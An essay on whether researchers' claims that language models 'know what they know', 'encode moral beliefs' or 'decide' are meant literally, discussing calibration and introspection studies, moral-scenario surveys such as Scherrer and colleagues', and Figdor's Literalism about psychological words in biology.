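The traditional analysis of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, rules out lucky guesses by requiring that a true belief also be justified. Most philosophers think truth, belief and justification are all necessary, but nearly all agree that they are not enough. In an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find water under a rock. They had reason to believe there was water there, and there was, but they didn't know it, so knowledge must also exclude this kind of luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces the same idea through several modern philosophers, including Bertrand Russell.

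"Knows what it knows" must contain a hidden question, because it would be trivial to say that a model knows the things it knows. "Juan knows who won the election" means that Juan knows the answer to "Who won the election?" Similarly, a model that knows what it knows can answer the question "What do I know?" If it knows that Paris is the capital of France, it must also know that it knows this, which means that it believes it knows and is right, not just by luck. It should also be able to tell what it doesn't know.

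People can know something without knowing that they know it. The philosopher Colin Radford described Albert, who says in a history quiz that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the answers right because he once learned these facts and never forgot them. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers reply that Albert tacitly believes it, and others that he doesn't know it. If Albert does know the date, he doesn't know that he knows it, because he thinks he is guessing.

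P(IK) tracks how likely the model is to answer correctly, which is different from whether it knows the answer. A good predictor of correct answers would give Albert a high score, though he thinks he is guessing, and a fairly high score to someone naming composite numbers at random. The line between knowing and not knowing is also arbitrary. Kadavath and colleagues usually count a question as known if more than half of the model's answers are right. For some results on word problems, they lowered the threshold to a quarter because the model got so few of them right more than half the time. At that threshold, a question the model gets right one time in three counts as known, though few people would say that a pupil with the same record knows the answer.

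Ordinary English may have a less demanding sense of "know". The philosopher John Hawthorne points out that if someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it seems enough to count those who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. If this is a real sense of the word, "the model knows the answer" could be literal without implying that the model has any justification. But the philosophers who recognise this sense still require a true belief, and a correct answer shows belief only if whatever gives the answer can have beliefs.

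### Predicting success from the question alone

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of science questions and 30% of history questions. A predictor that uses only the subject could assign 0.9 to every science question and 0.3 to every history question, and it would be perfectly calibrated. On a test with equal numbers of both, its AUROC would be about 0.81, not far below the 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues' largest model reached on trivia. Yet it would assign 0.3 both to a history question the model always gets right and to one the model always gets wrong. Anyone who had seen the model's scores in each subject could make the same predictions.

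Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such clues predict correct answers. They trained a classifier to predict whether Meta's Llama 3 8B would answer factual questions correctly. The classifier received no information from Llama, only a summary of each question's text by a separate, much smaller model with 22.7 million parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. On the dataset where it scored 0.83, a classifier that used Llama's internal activity scored 0.89. When the test questions covered different subjects from the training questions, the question-only classifier's score fell to 0.58 and the other's to 0.70. Llama's internal activity carried extra information, but much of the apparent self-knowledge came from the questions.

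Kadavath and colleagues had checked for this problem by comparing two models of about equal ability trained on different text. On 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. So P(IK) reflected something specific to each model, but only slightly.

Later comparisons found even less. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's own predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and those of Qwen2.5 72B, an unrelated model, were right 78.2% of the time. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks.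 If models knew their own strengths, a model that said yes to a question should do better on it than one that said no. The difference was very small, and on most benchmarks it disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy.

The exception was a set of mathematics problems. Models trained to reason step by step often solved these before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the ability they are looking for, which they define as assessing one's capabilities without using them. The ordinary notion of knowing what one can do is less strict, and allows someone who wonders whether she can solve a crossword clue to find out by trying it.

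Other recent studies suggest that models have little special insight into themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that the probability a model gives to its own answers carries some information particular to that model. But when the researchers trained one model to put its accuracy into words, a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well.

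These results count against privileged access, the idea that a model can find out about itself in a way that others can't. They do not by themselves show that models don't know what they know. A man with amnesia and his doctor may both learn from the same language test that he knows Portuguese. The coarseness of a model's self-assessments does count against self-knowledge, because a model can know that it is weak at history without knowing which dates it knows.

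If "knows what it knows" means only "reliably predicts its own accuracy", the title is true of Kadavath and colleagues' models for the kinds of question they were trained on, but holds inconsistently for other kinds. The experiments do not establish that the title is true in the ordinary sense of "knows". They show only a slight ability to distinguish what a particular model can answer from what any similar model can, and they do not show that the model knows the answers in the first place.

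### What a dictionary lacks

Hofweber and colleagues find it too simple to argue that a model knows Paris is the capital of France because it can tell people so, and that it therefore has beliefs, since knowing something involves believing it. People can also learn from things that merely carry information. They can learn from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. Tracks in the snow can show them which animals have passed, but the snow certainly doesn't know.

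Suppose the editors of a dictionary checked a sample of its entries and printed next to each entry the probability that it is correct. The dictionary would contain well-calibrated information about its own reliability, but it still wouldn't know anything. Since the thin reading could be true of this dictionary, there is good reason to doubt that this reading captures what people ordinarily mean by knowing what one knows.

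Hofweber and colleagues hold that a believer needs internal states that represent the world and have truth as their standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but argue that the states of a merely pretrained model have a different standard, which is to help predict text. A false representation would meet that standard if it predicted the text well. A model's states could come to have truth as their standard through training that rewards truthful answers, a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text that people chose because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward only what seems true to them.

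On this account, the pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied had no beliefs about Paris, so they could not know anything about it, or know that they knew. But the training for P(IK) did reward accurate predictions, so the resulting network is a better candidate for beliefs about its own success at trivia than for beliefs about trivia. The account also makes belief depend on a model's history. Two identical networks could differ in whether they have beliefs if one learned from text people had selected for truth and the other from text that happened to be true.

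One might instead look at how a system's answers relate to one another. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. They conclude that Llama doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but does know it if knowledge requires only a justified true belief, since it could explain the classification correctly step by step. The first definition seems too strict, because plenty of people would give the same three answers, and few would conclude that these people don't know a platypus is a mammal. Still, a system that worked out what its answers implied and corrected them when they conflicted would be less like a dictionary than one that only stored them.

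### Testing and training self-knowledge

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models' answers to questions about grammar draw on their own internal states. They compared the probabilities that each of 21 models gave to paired sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They also asked each model directly, for example, which sentence was better English. Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed about particular pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

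If a model consults its own state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also found none, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models had no correct answer to agree on. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, and they deliberately did not train the models to introspect.

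In their title, "knowledge of language" means the probabilities a model gives to sentences. This is more like a child's knowledge of grammatical rules that she follows but couldn't state than like knowledge of facts. A model could fail to report these probabilities and still know which trivia questions it can answer.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train the missing ability. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Simply counting how often the two match is misleading, because a model that gets 90% of the questions right and always claims to know would match 90% of the time. So they borrowed a measure from psychology:

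*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says it knows the answer, and *F* is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A *d'* of 0 means the model says it knows the answer equally often in both groups, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 is close to perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.94. It reportedly claimed to know about 95% of the answers it got right and about 77% of those it got wrong.

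The training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes and shifts the model towards the copies that score best. When a copy says it knows an answer, it earns two points if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. When it says it doesn't know, it earns one point either way. Training raised *d'* from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B, a small model. Before training, the model said it knew about 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards the figures were about 71% and 31%. The model also got better at saying "I don't know" when given that option, which the training had not covered.

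To check that models weren't just responding to familiar topics, Park and colleagues taught an even smaller model facts about invented events, until it answered about half the questions correctly. Its *d'* on these questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65 after the self-knowledge training, which used only ordinary trivia. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than calibration on ordinary trivia, since the model could not have been trained on these events anywhere else. But some invented facts may be easier than others to learn or guess. It would help to test whether an unrelated model could predict the same successes, as Qwen could for Llama.

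Park and colleagues call their measure an operational definition of metacognitive ability, but they use the term to mean more than *d'*. They run several experiments to rule out that a high score comes from shortcuts rather than access to what the model knows, and they conclude that models remain below human standards even at simple recall.

### Knowledge and credence compared

Claims that a model knows something are harder to read literally than claims that it has some credence. "The model has a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" requires only that the model have a degree of confidence. "The model knows that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" also requires that he did, that the model believes it, and that the model isn't right by luck. "The model knows that it knows" requires the model to have a second belief, about itself, that is also true and not by luck.

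These extra conditions make a literal claim more likely to be false, which doesn't show that it was meant in another sense. But they do affect what the evidence for a claim suggests about its meaning. Measurements of confidence are at least attempts to detect a degree of confidence, whereas Kadavath and colleagues' experiments measure how often a model is right and how well it predicts this, not whether it believes its answers. Their glossary also defines "I know" to match what they measured, so the thin reading has stronger support here than it has for "confidence". However, their remarks about composite numbers and general difficulty suggest that they hoped to capture knowledge in something closer to the ordinary sense.

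Some researchers avoid the word "know" for this reason. Hase and colleagues (2023), quoted by Fierro and colleagues, wrote about models' beliefs because they found it "relatively more difficult" to say that a model knows something.

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether language models know things. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly from these two fields. Among the philosophers, 54% said that models don't know things now and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said they don't and 34% said they do. The two groups may disagree partly about what "know" means, since about half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is just true belief, while about half of the philosophers disagreed. So a computer scientist who writes that a model knows something may mean it literally, but in a sense that many philosophers would not accept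 as knowledge.

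## What "a model encodes moral beliefs" says

Scherrer and colleagues called their paper *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, which claims that models encode beliefs but not quite that they believe anything. A section headed "Defining and Estimating Beliefs encoded in LLMs" gives formulas for what they measured. If any mental word in this research is defined only by a study's procedure, "beliefs" in this paper should be a good candidate.

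### The survey

In May and June 2023, Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models from seven companies 1,367 short moral scenarios. (The paper also gives the total as 1,767, but its own counts add up to 1,367.) Each scenario describes a situation and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit them. The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios have no obvious answer. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life, and the child can assist or refuse.

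The scenarios are based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and human annotators confirmed that one action was clearly preferable in each. For the high-ambiguity set, Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios by hand and used an older OpenAI model to write more in the same style.

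Small changes of wording can change a model's answer, so the researchers asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders. Depending on the template, they asked the model to answer "A" or "B", to repeat the action it would take, or to say whether it prefers one action over the other.

In low-ambiguity scenarios, most models favoured the commonsense action, and those that were unsure were mostly the smallest. Some answers about sports and games were surprising. For example, 11 of the 28 models would have a basketball player fake a foul to win a free throw, according to *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a plain-language account of the survey.

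In high-ambiguity scenarios, most models had no clear preference, but seven did, with an average split of about 80% to 20%. Of these seven, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude agreed strongly with one another. All four preferred to refuse the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the models these leanings. The models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the scenarios.

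### From answers to numbers

The basic measure is the action likelihood, the probability that a model's answer expresses a preference for a given action. For an action *a* and a question *x*, it is

*p*(*a* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *x*),

where the sum runs over every text *s* that expresses a preference for *a*. Hofweber and colleagues add up assenting answers in the same way. Companies often don't reveal the probabilities of such texts, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated action likelihoods by sampling. They asked each form of a question five times for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten times for high-ambiguity ones, and counted the answers.

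The marginal action likelihood averages this over the question forms:

*p*(*a* | *Z*(*x*)) = Σ *p*(*z*) *p*(*a* | *z*(*x*)).

Here *Z* is the set of forms, *z*(*x*) is the question in form *z*, and *p*(*z*) is the weight of that form. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six forms equally, but they say that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

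Action entropy measures how divided a model is between the actions:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*).

With two actions, the action entropy is 0 bits if the model always picks the same one and 1 bit if it picks each half the time. Researchers can calculate action entropy for a single question form, or use the marginal likelihoods to calculate the marginal action entropy.

Question-form consistency measures how little the wording matters. If *p*<sub>*z*</sub> is the model's distribution over the actions on form *z*, and *p̄* is the average of the six distributions, the consistency is

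1 − (1/6) Σ KL(*p*<sub>*z*</sub> ‖ *p̄*).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. It equals Σ *p*<sub>*z*</sub>(*a*) log₂(*p*<sub>*z*</sub>(*a*) / *p̄*(*a*)), which is 0 when the two are identical. A model that responds the same way to all six forms therefore has a consistency of 1.

### Which of these models has a moral belief?

Suppose three models face the scenario of the dying mother. Model A refuses half the time on every form of the question. Model B always refuses on three of the forms and never on the other three. Model C refuses 90% of the time on every form.

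| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood of refusing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Marginal action entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Average entropy on a single form | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Question-form consistency | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For Model B, each form contributes a divergence of 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1, so the average is 1 and the consistency is 0. With equal weights, the marginal entropy equals the average entropy on a single form plus (1 − consistency). All of Model A's uncertainty is present within each form, while all of Model B's comes from changes in the form.

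Model B might pick whichever action is listed first. Shi and Scherrer give this as an example of a model with high certainty and low consistency, and call such results hard to interpret. Someone who always ticks the first box on a questionnaire may have firm views about assisted suicide, but you can't learn them from the answers.

Shi and Scherrer would say that Model A expresses no strong opinion. That is the natural interpretation, but a person might also answer at random because of a definite moral belief that both actions are equally acceptable. Someone else might be exactly 50% confident that refusing is right. The numbers are the same in all these cases, and can even be the same for a model that doesn't answer, because Scherrer and colleagues entered a likelihood of 0.5 for each form without a valid answer.

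Model C is the best candidate for having a moral belief, but the questions are about what the model would do or prefer, not what is right. A basketball player can admit that he would fake a foul and still think it wrong. Even perfectly consistent answers would be evidence of a moral belief only if there were also reason to think they reflect what the model considers right.

### Does "belief" mean only what the formulas define?

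An operational definition would make that further step unnecessary. "GPT-4 encodes the belief that one should refuse" would just mean that GPT-4 has a high marginal likelihood of refusing. Scherrer and colleagues come close to this definition when they call the action likelihood their "target estimand", the quantity they want to estimate. Shi and Scherrer come closer when they explain that the more reliably a model chooses an action, the more certain it is about that action.

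Other researchers have defined their terms similarly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which models are given psychological tests. It uses psychological terms such as "values" and "morality" to refer to systematic patterns in a model's responses, and explicitly not to genuine psychological states underneath them.

One way to tell whether a definition is operational is to ask what would count as a mistake. Suppose researchers count every pupil who receives free school meals as poor, and a reader points out that one girl's family has no money but never applied for the meals. If the researchers reply that they missed a poor pupil, they are using free meals as a sign of poverty. If they reply that she isn't poor in their sense, they have defined "poor" operationally. Similarly, one can ask whether Scherrer and colleagues would accept that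 a better measure could show theirs to be wrong about a model's beliefs.

They would certainly accept that ten samples may give a poor estimate of a probability, but that is only an error in estimating the quantity they defined. Some of their remarks allow for a deeper error. They prefer their own scenarios to ethics questionnaires because they doubt that models' answers to the questionnaires reflect the models' "actual preferences" in specific situations. This doubt makes sense only if a procedure can get a model's preferences wrong. They also write that models like Model B "appear to encode specific beliefs" but that such interpretations lack robustness, and no interpretation would be needed if the formulas settled what a model believes.

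The template weights support the same conclusion. If "belief" meant the marginal action likelihood, an analyst could change what a model believes by giving more weight to one template, without touching the model. Scherrer and colleagues say that different weights lead to different *inferences*, which suggests that they are trying to infer something that doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of weights. But they say these inferences are about the marginal action likelihood, so a defender of the operational reading could take the remark as an admission that the definition has a free parameter.

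A dispute over another study shows more clearly how researchers treat such measures. Takemoto (2024) had models decide which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and concluded that the models' preferences largely resembled humans'. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results. But when they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed. They wrote that the earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

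If "preference" had meant only the result of Takemoto's procedure, successfully repeating it would have confirmed his conclusions. Oh and Demberg took the reversal to undermine his conclusions because they expected a real moral preference to stay the same when the labels changed. Their criticism doesn't apply directly to Scherrer and colleagues, who vary both the order and the template, but it shows that researchers in this field want more than strictly operational definitions.

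Later work using Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios also distinguishes consistency from good moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model by rewarding it for moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good. Before training, reversing the order of the two actions changed the model's decision in 14.3% of high-ambiguity cases, compared with 6.6% afterwards. But the model sided with the narrator of a personal conflict about as often as before, even when the other party told the story, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers conclude that training can improve consistency without improving the moral judgement that consistency "is meant to signal".

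This finding shows that the researchers treat consistency as a fallible sign of moral belief. The trained model may still have moral beliefs, since a person can hold bad moral beliefs very consistently.

So a strictly operational reading doesn't fit how Scherrer and colleagues, or later researchers, reason about their results. But their measure could be fallible without being a measure of belief. They might be trying to detect a stable disposition to favour certain actions however the question is asked. Such a disposition would be more than the output of a procedure, and a procedure could misidentify it, yet a system could have it without believing anything. The test of what counts as a mistake can't rule out this technical sense of "belief".

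### Stability in later models

If "moral belief" does mean a stable disposition, newer studies give mixed evidence about whether models have any. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who is to blame. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than changed when the models were asked the same question again. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

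The way Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the verdict mattered most. They tested three alternatives to their standard question: asking for an explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate system message, and giving the model the story with no instructions. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same under all three. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of the unedited stories with the standard question, compared with 9.2% when they could respond freely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think such results challenge the assumption that these tests measure stable dispositions.

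Some of this instability may be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change who seems responsible. A person might also blame a friend when asked for a verdict but otherwise offer only sympathy and advice, without having changed their mind.

Simple rewording seems to affect recent models less. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten scenarios, each worded two ways. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, and a model can handle rewording well and still be sensitive to the form of the task.

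A believer should also give compatible answers to related questions. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three models to answer from an assigned moral position, such as utilitarianism, and posed several variants of the same dilemma. They translated the answers into logical statements and found contradiction rates as high as 78%. They say the models failed to stick to their own commitments, but the positions were assigned, so the contradictions don't show that the models' own moral beliefs are incoherent. Similarly, a student who argues badly for utilitarianism in a debate hasn't shown that her own beliefs are. All three models were also fairly small.

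### "Choice" in quotation marks, "beliefs" without

Scherrer and colleagues put "choose", "preferring" and "survey respondents" in quotation marks, but not "beliefs". One explanation is that they doubt whether models choose anything but not whether models encode beliefs.

This explanation gets further support from the paper's remark that surveys of people's opinions assume that respondents have agency, and that researchers disagree about whether language models have any. Choosing is something an agent does, but believing is not an act, and a completely paralysed person still has beliefs. One could therefore consistently doubt that models make choices and still say literally that they have beliefs, though philosophers who define belief by how someone is disposed to behave may find belief and choice harder to separate.

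But Scherrer and colleagues don't use quotation marks consistently. They put them around models' "choices" and drop them two sentences later, and they do the same with "preference". Shi and Scherrer put quotation marks around "opinion" when they introduce a table, but in the table they say that a certain and consistent model has a fixed opinion. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put "moral judgments" in quotation marks in their summary but not in their title. Because usage is so inconsistent, missing quotation marks are weak evidence that an author means a word literally. The marks around "choose" are stronger evidence because the remark about agency gives a reason for them.

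Scherrer and colleagues also write that action entropy measures a model's confidence in its preference "rather than the confidence in its token outputs". This looks like better evidence for a literal reading, because it counts against treating confidence as the probability of a particular piece of text. But action entropy still comes from token probabilities, so "confidence" could still be shorthand for probabilities over meanings.

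Confidence in a preference also differs from credence in a moral claim. A doctor who is only 60% sure that assisting a suicide is wrong might refuse every time, to be safe. Her action entropy would be 0 even though she is far from certain that assisting is wrong.

### Beliefs in a model and beliefs of a model

The word "encoded" may explain why Scherrer and colleagues didn't put "beliefs" in quotation marks. An etiquette manual from the 1950s encodes beliefs about how wives should treat their husbands. These are real beliefs in the ordinary sense, but the manual's writers and their contemporaries held them, not the manual itself. On this reading, "GPT-4 encodes moral beliefs" could be literally true even if GPT-4 has no mental states.

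In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) draw a related distinction between beliefs *of* language models, which they want to study, and knowledge *in* them. A model may contain much knowledge for its users without knowing anything itself. In their view, a believer should, among other things, respond to new information and show some logical consistency. They tested models with about 100 million parameters, which gave matching answers to differently worded questions less than 70% of the time. They concluded that the models had the qualities of believers only to a limited extent. By this standard, Model B's inconsistency would count against its having a belief about the mother's request, as well as against the reliability of the survey.

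Scherrer and colleagues' title combines "beliefs" with "in", so it fits neither half of this contrast. "Encoded in" doesn't settle whether the beliefs belong to the model, because the phrase can also describe a system's own states. For example, neuroscientists say that memories are encoded in a brain, and those memories belong to the person with that brain.

The rest of the paper gives some reasons to doubt that a model's beliefs are like those in a manual. Scherrer and colleagues treat each model as a respondent in its own right, unlike studies that use models to simulate people from particular backgrounds. They also suggest that training on human preferences instilled leanings that carried over to ambiguous scenarios. If so, a model may have a firm preference about a situation that none of the people who trained it considered, and it is hard to say whose belief it would be encoding. However,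 a legal code can also have implications for cases its drafters never imagined, and no one concludes that the code has beliefs of its own.

Shi and Scherrer are less guarded, writing that models can "form views" that nobody intended and that people will need to understand how they are shaping models' moral beliefs. They attribute the beliefs to the models without using "encoded" or putting "beliefs" in quotation marks. This is the clearest support for a literal reading, though it comes from a short summary for a general audience, where authors tend to choose their words less carefully.

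The word "moral" adds a further difficulty because philosophers dispute whether moral judgements are beliefs. Hase and colleagues define a belief as an informational state that is separate from any motivation. The belief that it is raining fits this definition, because it makes people take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. But someone who sincerely judges that cheating is wrong usually has some inclination not to cheat. This is one reason some philosophers, such as A. J. Ayer, have thought that moral judgements are closer to desires or feelings. Others reply that moral judgements are beliefs and that the motivation comes from a separate desire to do what is right.

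If Ayer was right, people don't have moral beliefs in the strict sense either, and "preferences" would be a better word for what the survey is meant to detect. Scherrer and colleagues use both words, and their section on defining beliefs introduces the action likelihood as a way to quantify preferences. Even read literally, then, their title could mean that models believe refusing is right or that they prefer to refuse, and a person can do either without the other.

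## Whether the words name the same property in people and in models

A language model could have a stable disposition to favour certain actions, or an internal state that makes it answer or decline, without having the property that "belief" or "confidence" names in a person. Biologists faced a similar problem before machine learning researchers did. They reported that flies decide and neurons have preferences, and Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018) examines how to interpret those reports.

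### Figdor's argument by elimination

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, arranges Figdor's four options as answers to a series of questions. The first is whether "decides" means anything when a biologist applies it to a fly. On the nonsense view, it doesn't. If it does, the second question is whether the biologist means it literally. On the metaphor view, the biologist doesn't. If the biologist does, the third question is whether the word names the same property in flies as in people. On the technical view it names a different one, and on Literalism it names the same one.

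Figdor treats Literalism as the default, since biologists seem to be reporting facts in familiar words, and tries to show that none of its rivals is convincing. She considers only peer-reviewed research, so popular writing such as Richard Dawkins's on selfish genes doesn't count for or against her view. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she allows that "maybe this is all bad science" and that only humans might have psychological properties. Reports that flies decide would then be false, but still literal. Her cases all come from biology, but she says that this limit reflects the evidence so far, not the meaning of the words, and that advances in artificial intelligence may well remove it.

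The nonsense view comes from the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker. They hold that rules govern the meaningful use of psychological words, and that neuroscientists who write about what neurons prefer break those rules without supplying new ones. On this view, "this neuron prefers vertical lines" is meaningless rather than false, much like "Tuesday is asleep". Figdor replies that the rules have changed and now depend partly on the mathematical models life scientists use.

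Bennett and Hacker's charge of nonsense is hard to make against research on language models, because the researchers often give rules for applying their words. Scherrer and colleagues, for instance, give a formula for the preferences they attribute to models. But a new rule can give a word a new meaning, so someone who answers the charge by pointing to the formula may be defending the technical view instead of Literalism.

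Figdor dismisses the metaphor view because every reason she finds for it already assumes the words can't be literal. That leaves the technical view, which she considers the strongest alternative to her own.

### One equation for people and flies

Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, distinguishes two kinds of grounds for applying a word to something new. One is a qualitative likeness, such as that between an atom and a small solar system. The other is quantitative, in that the same mathematical model fits both cases. Ecologists, for example, first used the Lotka–Volterra equations to explain how the numbers of sharks and cod rise and fall, and later extended them to predators and prey on land. The word "predation" presumably means the same thing in both cases.

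Her main example is the drift-diffusion model of decision-making. Psychologists developed it for people choosing between two options, such as which of two blurred images contains a face. According to the model, a person gathers noisy evidence over time, keeps a running total, and responds when the total reaches the threshold for one of the options. The "drift" is the average speed at which the total moves towards a threshold, and it is lower when the task is harder.

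A simplified version with whole steps shows how this works. Suppose a fly is choosing between two odours, and each sniff adds 1 to a score if it favours the correct odour and subtracts 1 if it favours the other. The fly chooses when the score reaches +*N* or −*N*. If each sniff favours the correct odour with probability *p*, the fly's chance of choosing correctly is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

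With *p* = 0.6 and *N* = 3, the fly is right 77% of the time and needs about 8 sniffs on average. If the odours are more alike, so that *p* is 0.55, it is right 65% of the time and needs about 9 sniffs. A more cautious fly, with *p* = 0.6 and *N* = 6, is right 92% of the time but needs about 25 sniffs. The model therefore predicts how difficulty, speed and accuracy vary together.

DasGupta and colleagues (2014) trained fruit flies to choose the more concentrated of two odours, and then varied the concentrations. As the model predicts, the flies did worse when the concentrations were closer. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies to reach a similar accuracy. Figdor takes the model's success with both people and flies as evidence that they share a capacity, and that "decides" names this capacity in both.

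### Traffic is not a liquid

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, argues that a model's success in a new area doesn't show that everything it described in the old area is present in the new one. For example, the equations of fluid dynamics also predict the flow of cars on a motorway, because density and flow rate are related in traffic much as they are in liquids, but this doesn't make traffic a liquid. A quantitative model leaves out most features of what it describes, and may even misdescribe it. Some models of liquids ignore the molecules that liquids are made of, which is partly why they also work for traffic.

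Drayson also observes that psychologists already assumed people make decisions and built the drift-diffusion model to study how. The model was never evidence for that assumption, so it is unclear why it should be evidence that flies decide.

The traffic example partly supports Figdor, though. Traffic isn't liquid, but it does have a flow rate, and "flow rate" plausibly names the same property in a river and on a motorway: how much passes a given point in a given time. A model that fits both cases can identify a property they share, even if they share little else. Whether the fly decides depends on whether deciding is like having a flow rate or like being a liquid. If deciding is just accumulating evidence up to a threshold, the fly does it, but if it also involves weighing options in the light of one's goals, the model has left out something essential. The equation fits equally well either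 way, so we can't use it to settle the question.

Even for people, a model's good fit to the data is weaker evidence about what happens inside them than it seems. Schall (2019) describes a "problem of mimicry" among models of response times, in which models with different designs can make similar predictions.

Drayson's other objection is that flies don't fit other scientific models of decision-making. Some describe a person who formulates a problem, identifies a goal, retrieves options from memory and picks a strategy for evaluating them. Others describe activity in particular brain regions. Researchers have not successfully applied either kind to flies, which lack the necessary reasoning skills or brain structures. Figdor accepts that such evidence can matter. If the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, she writes, there would still be good scientific reasons to deny that the water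 makes decisions. Drayson asks why there aren't also good scientific reasons to deny that flies do.

Figdor suspects that these richer models use a complicated human thinker as the standard for everyone else. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of human beings, and that models of information processing don't require a brain. Artificial intelligence rests on the idea that a non-biological system could do the same processing.

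This makes the objection weaker for language models than for flies. A program built around a language model can write out a goal, list some options and compare them, so models that describe steps of reasoning are more likely to fit it than to fit a fly, but models of the brain are not.

Drayson also objects to Figdor's claim that psychological concepts are changing. If flies make decisions, there are more decision-makers than people thought, but "decide" needn't mean anything new, just as "moon" didn't change its meaning when astronomers found more moons of Jupiter. The old concepts also weren't obviously restricted to humans. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have long been notorious for allowing that octopuses, Martians and even whole nations could have mental states.

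Figdor needs the change of concept to explain why the new uses sound odd, but claims about language models can be read literally without it. If Drayson is right, "the model believes that Paris is in France" could be true or false in the sense "believes" has always had. Drayson also notes that Figdor sometimes seems to use mathematical models to fix what "decides" refers to, so that whatever fits the drift-diffusion model counts as deciding. That would be a stipulation, and it would make Figdor's view hard to distinguish from the view that the words have a technical meaning.

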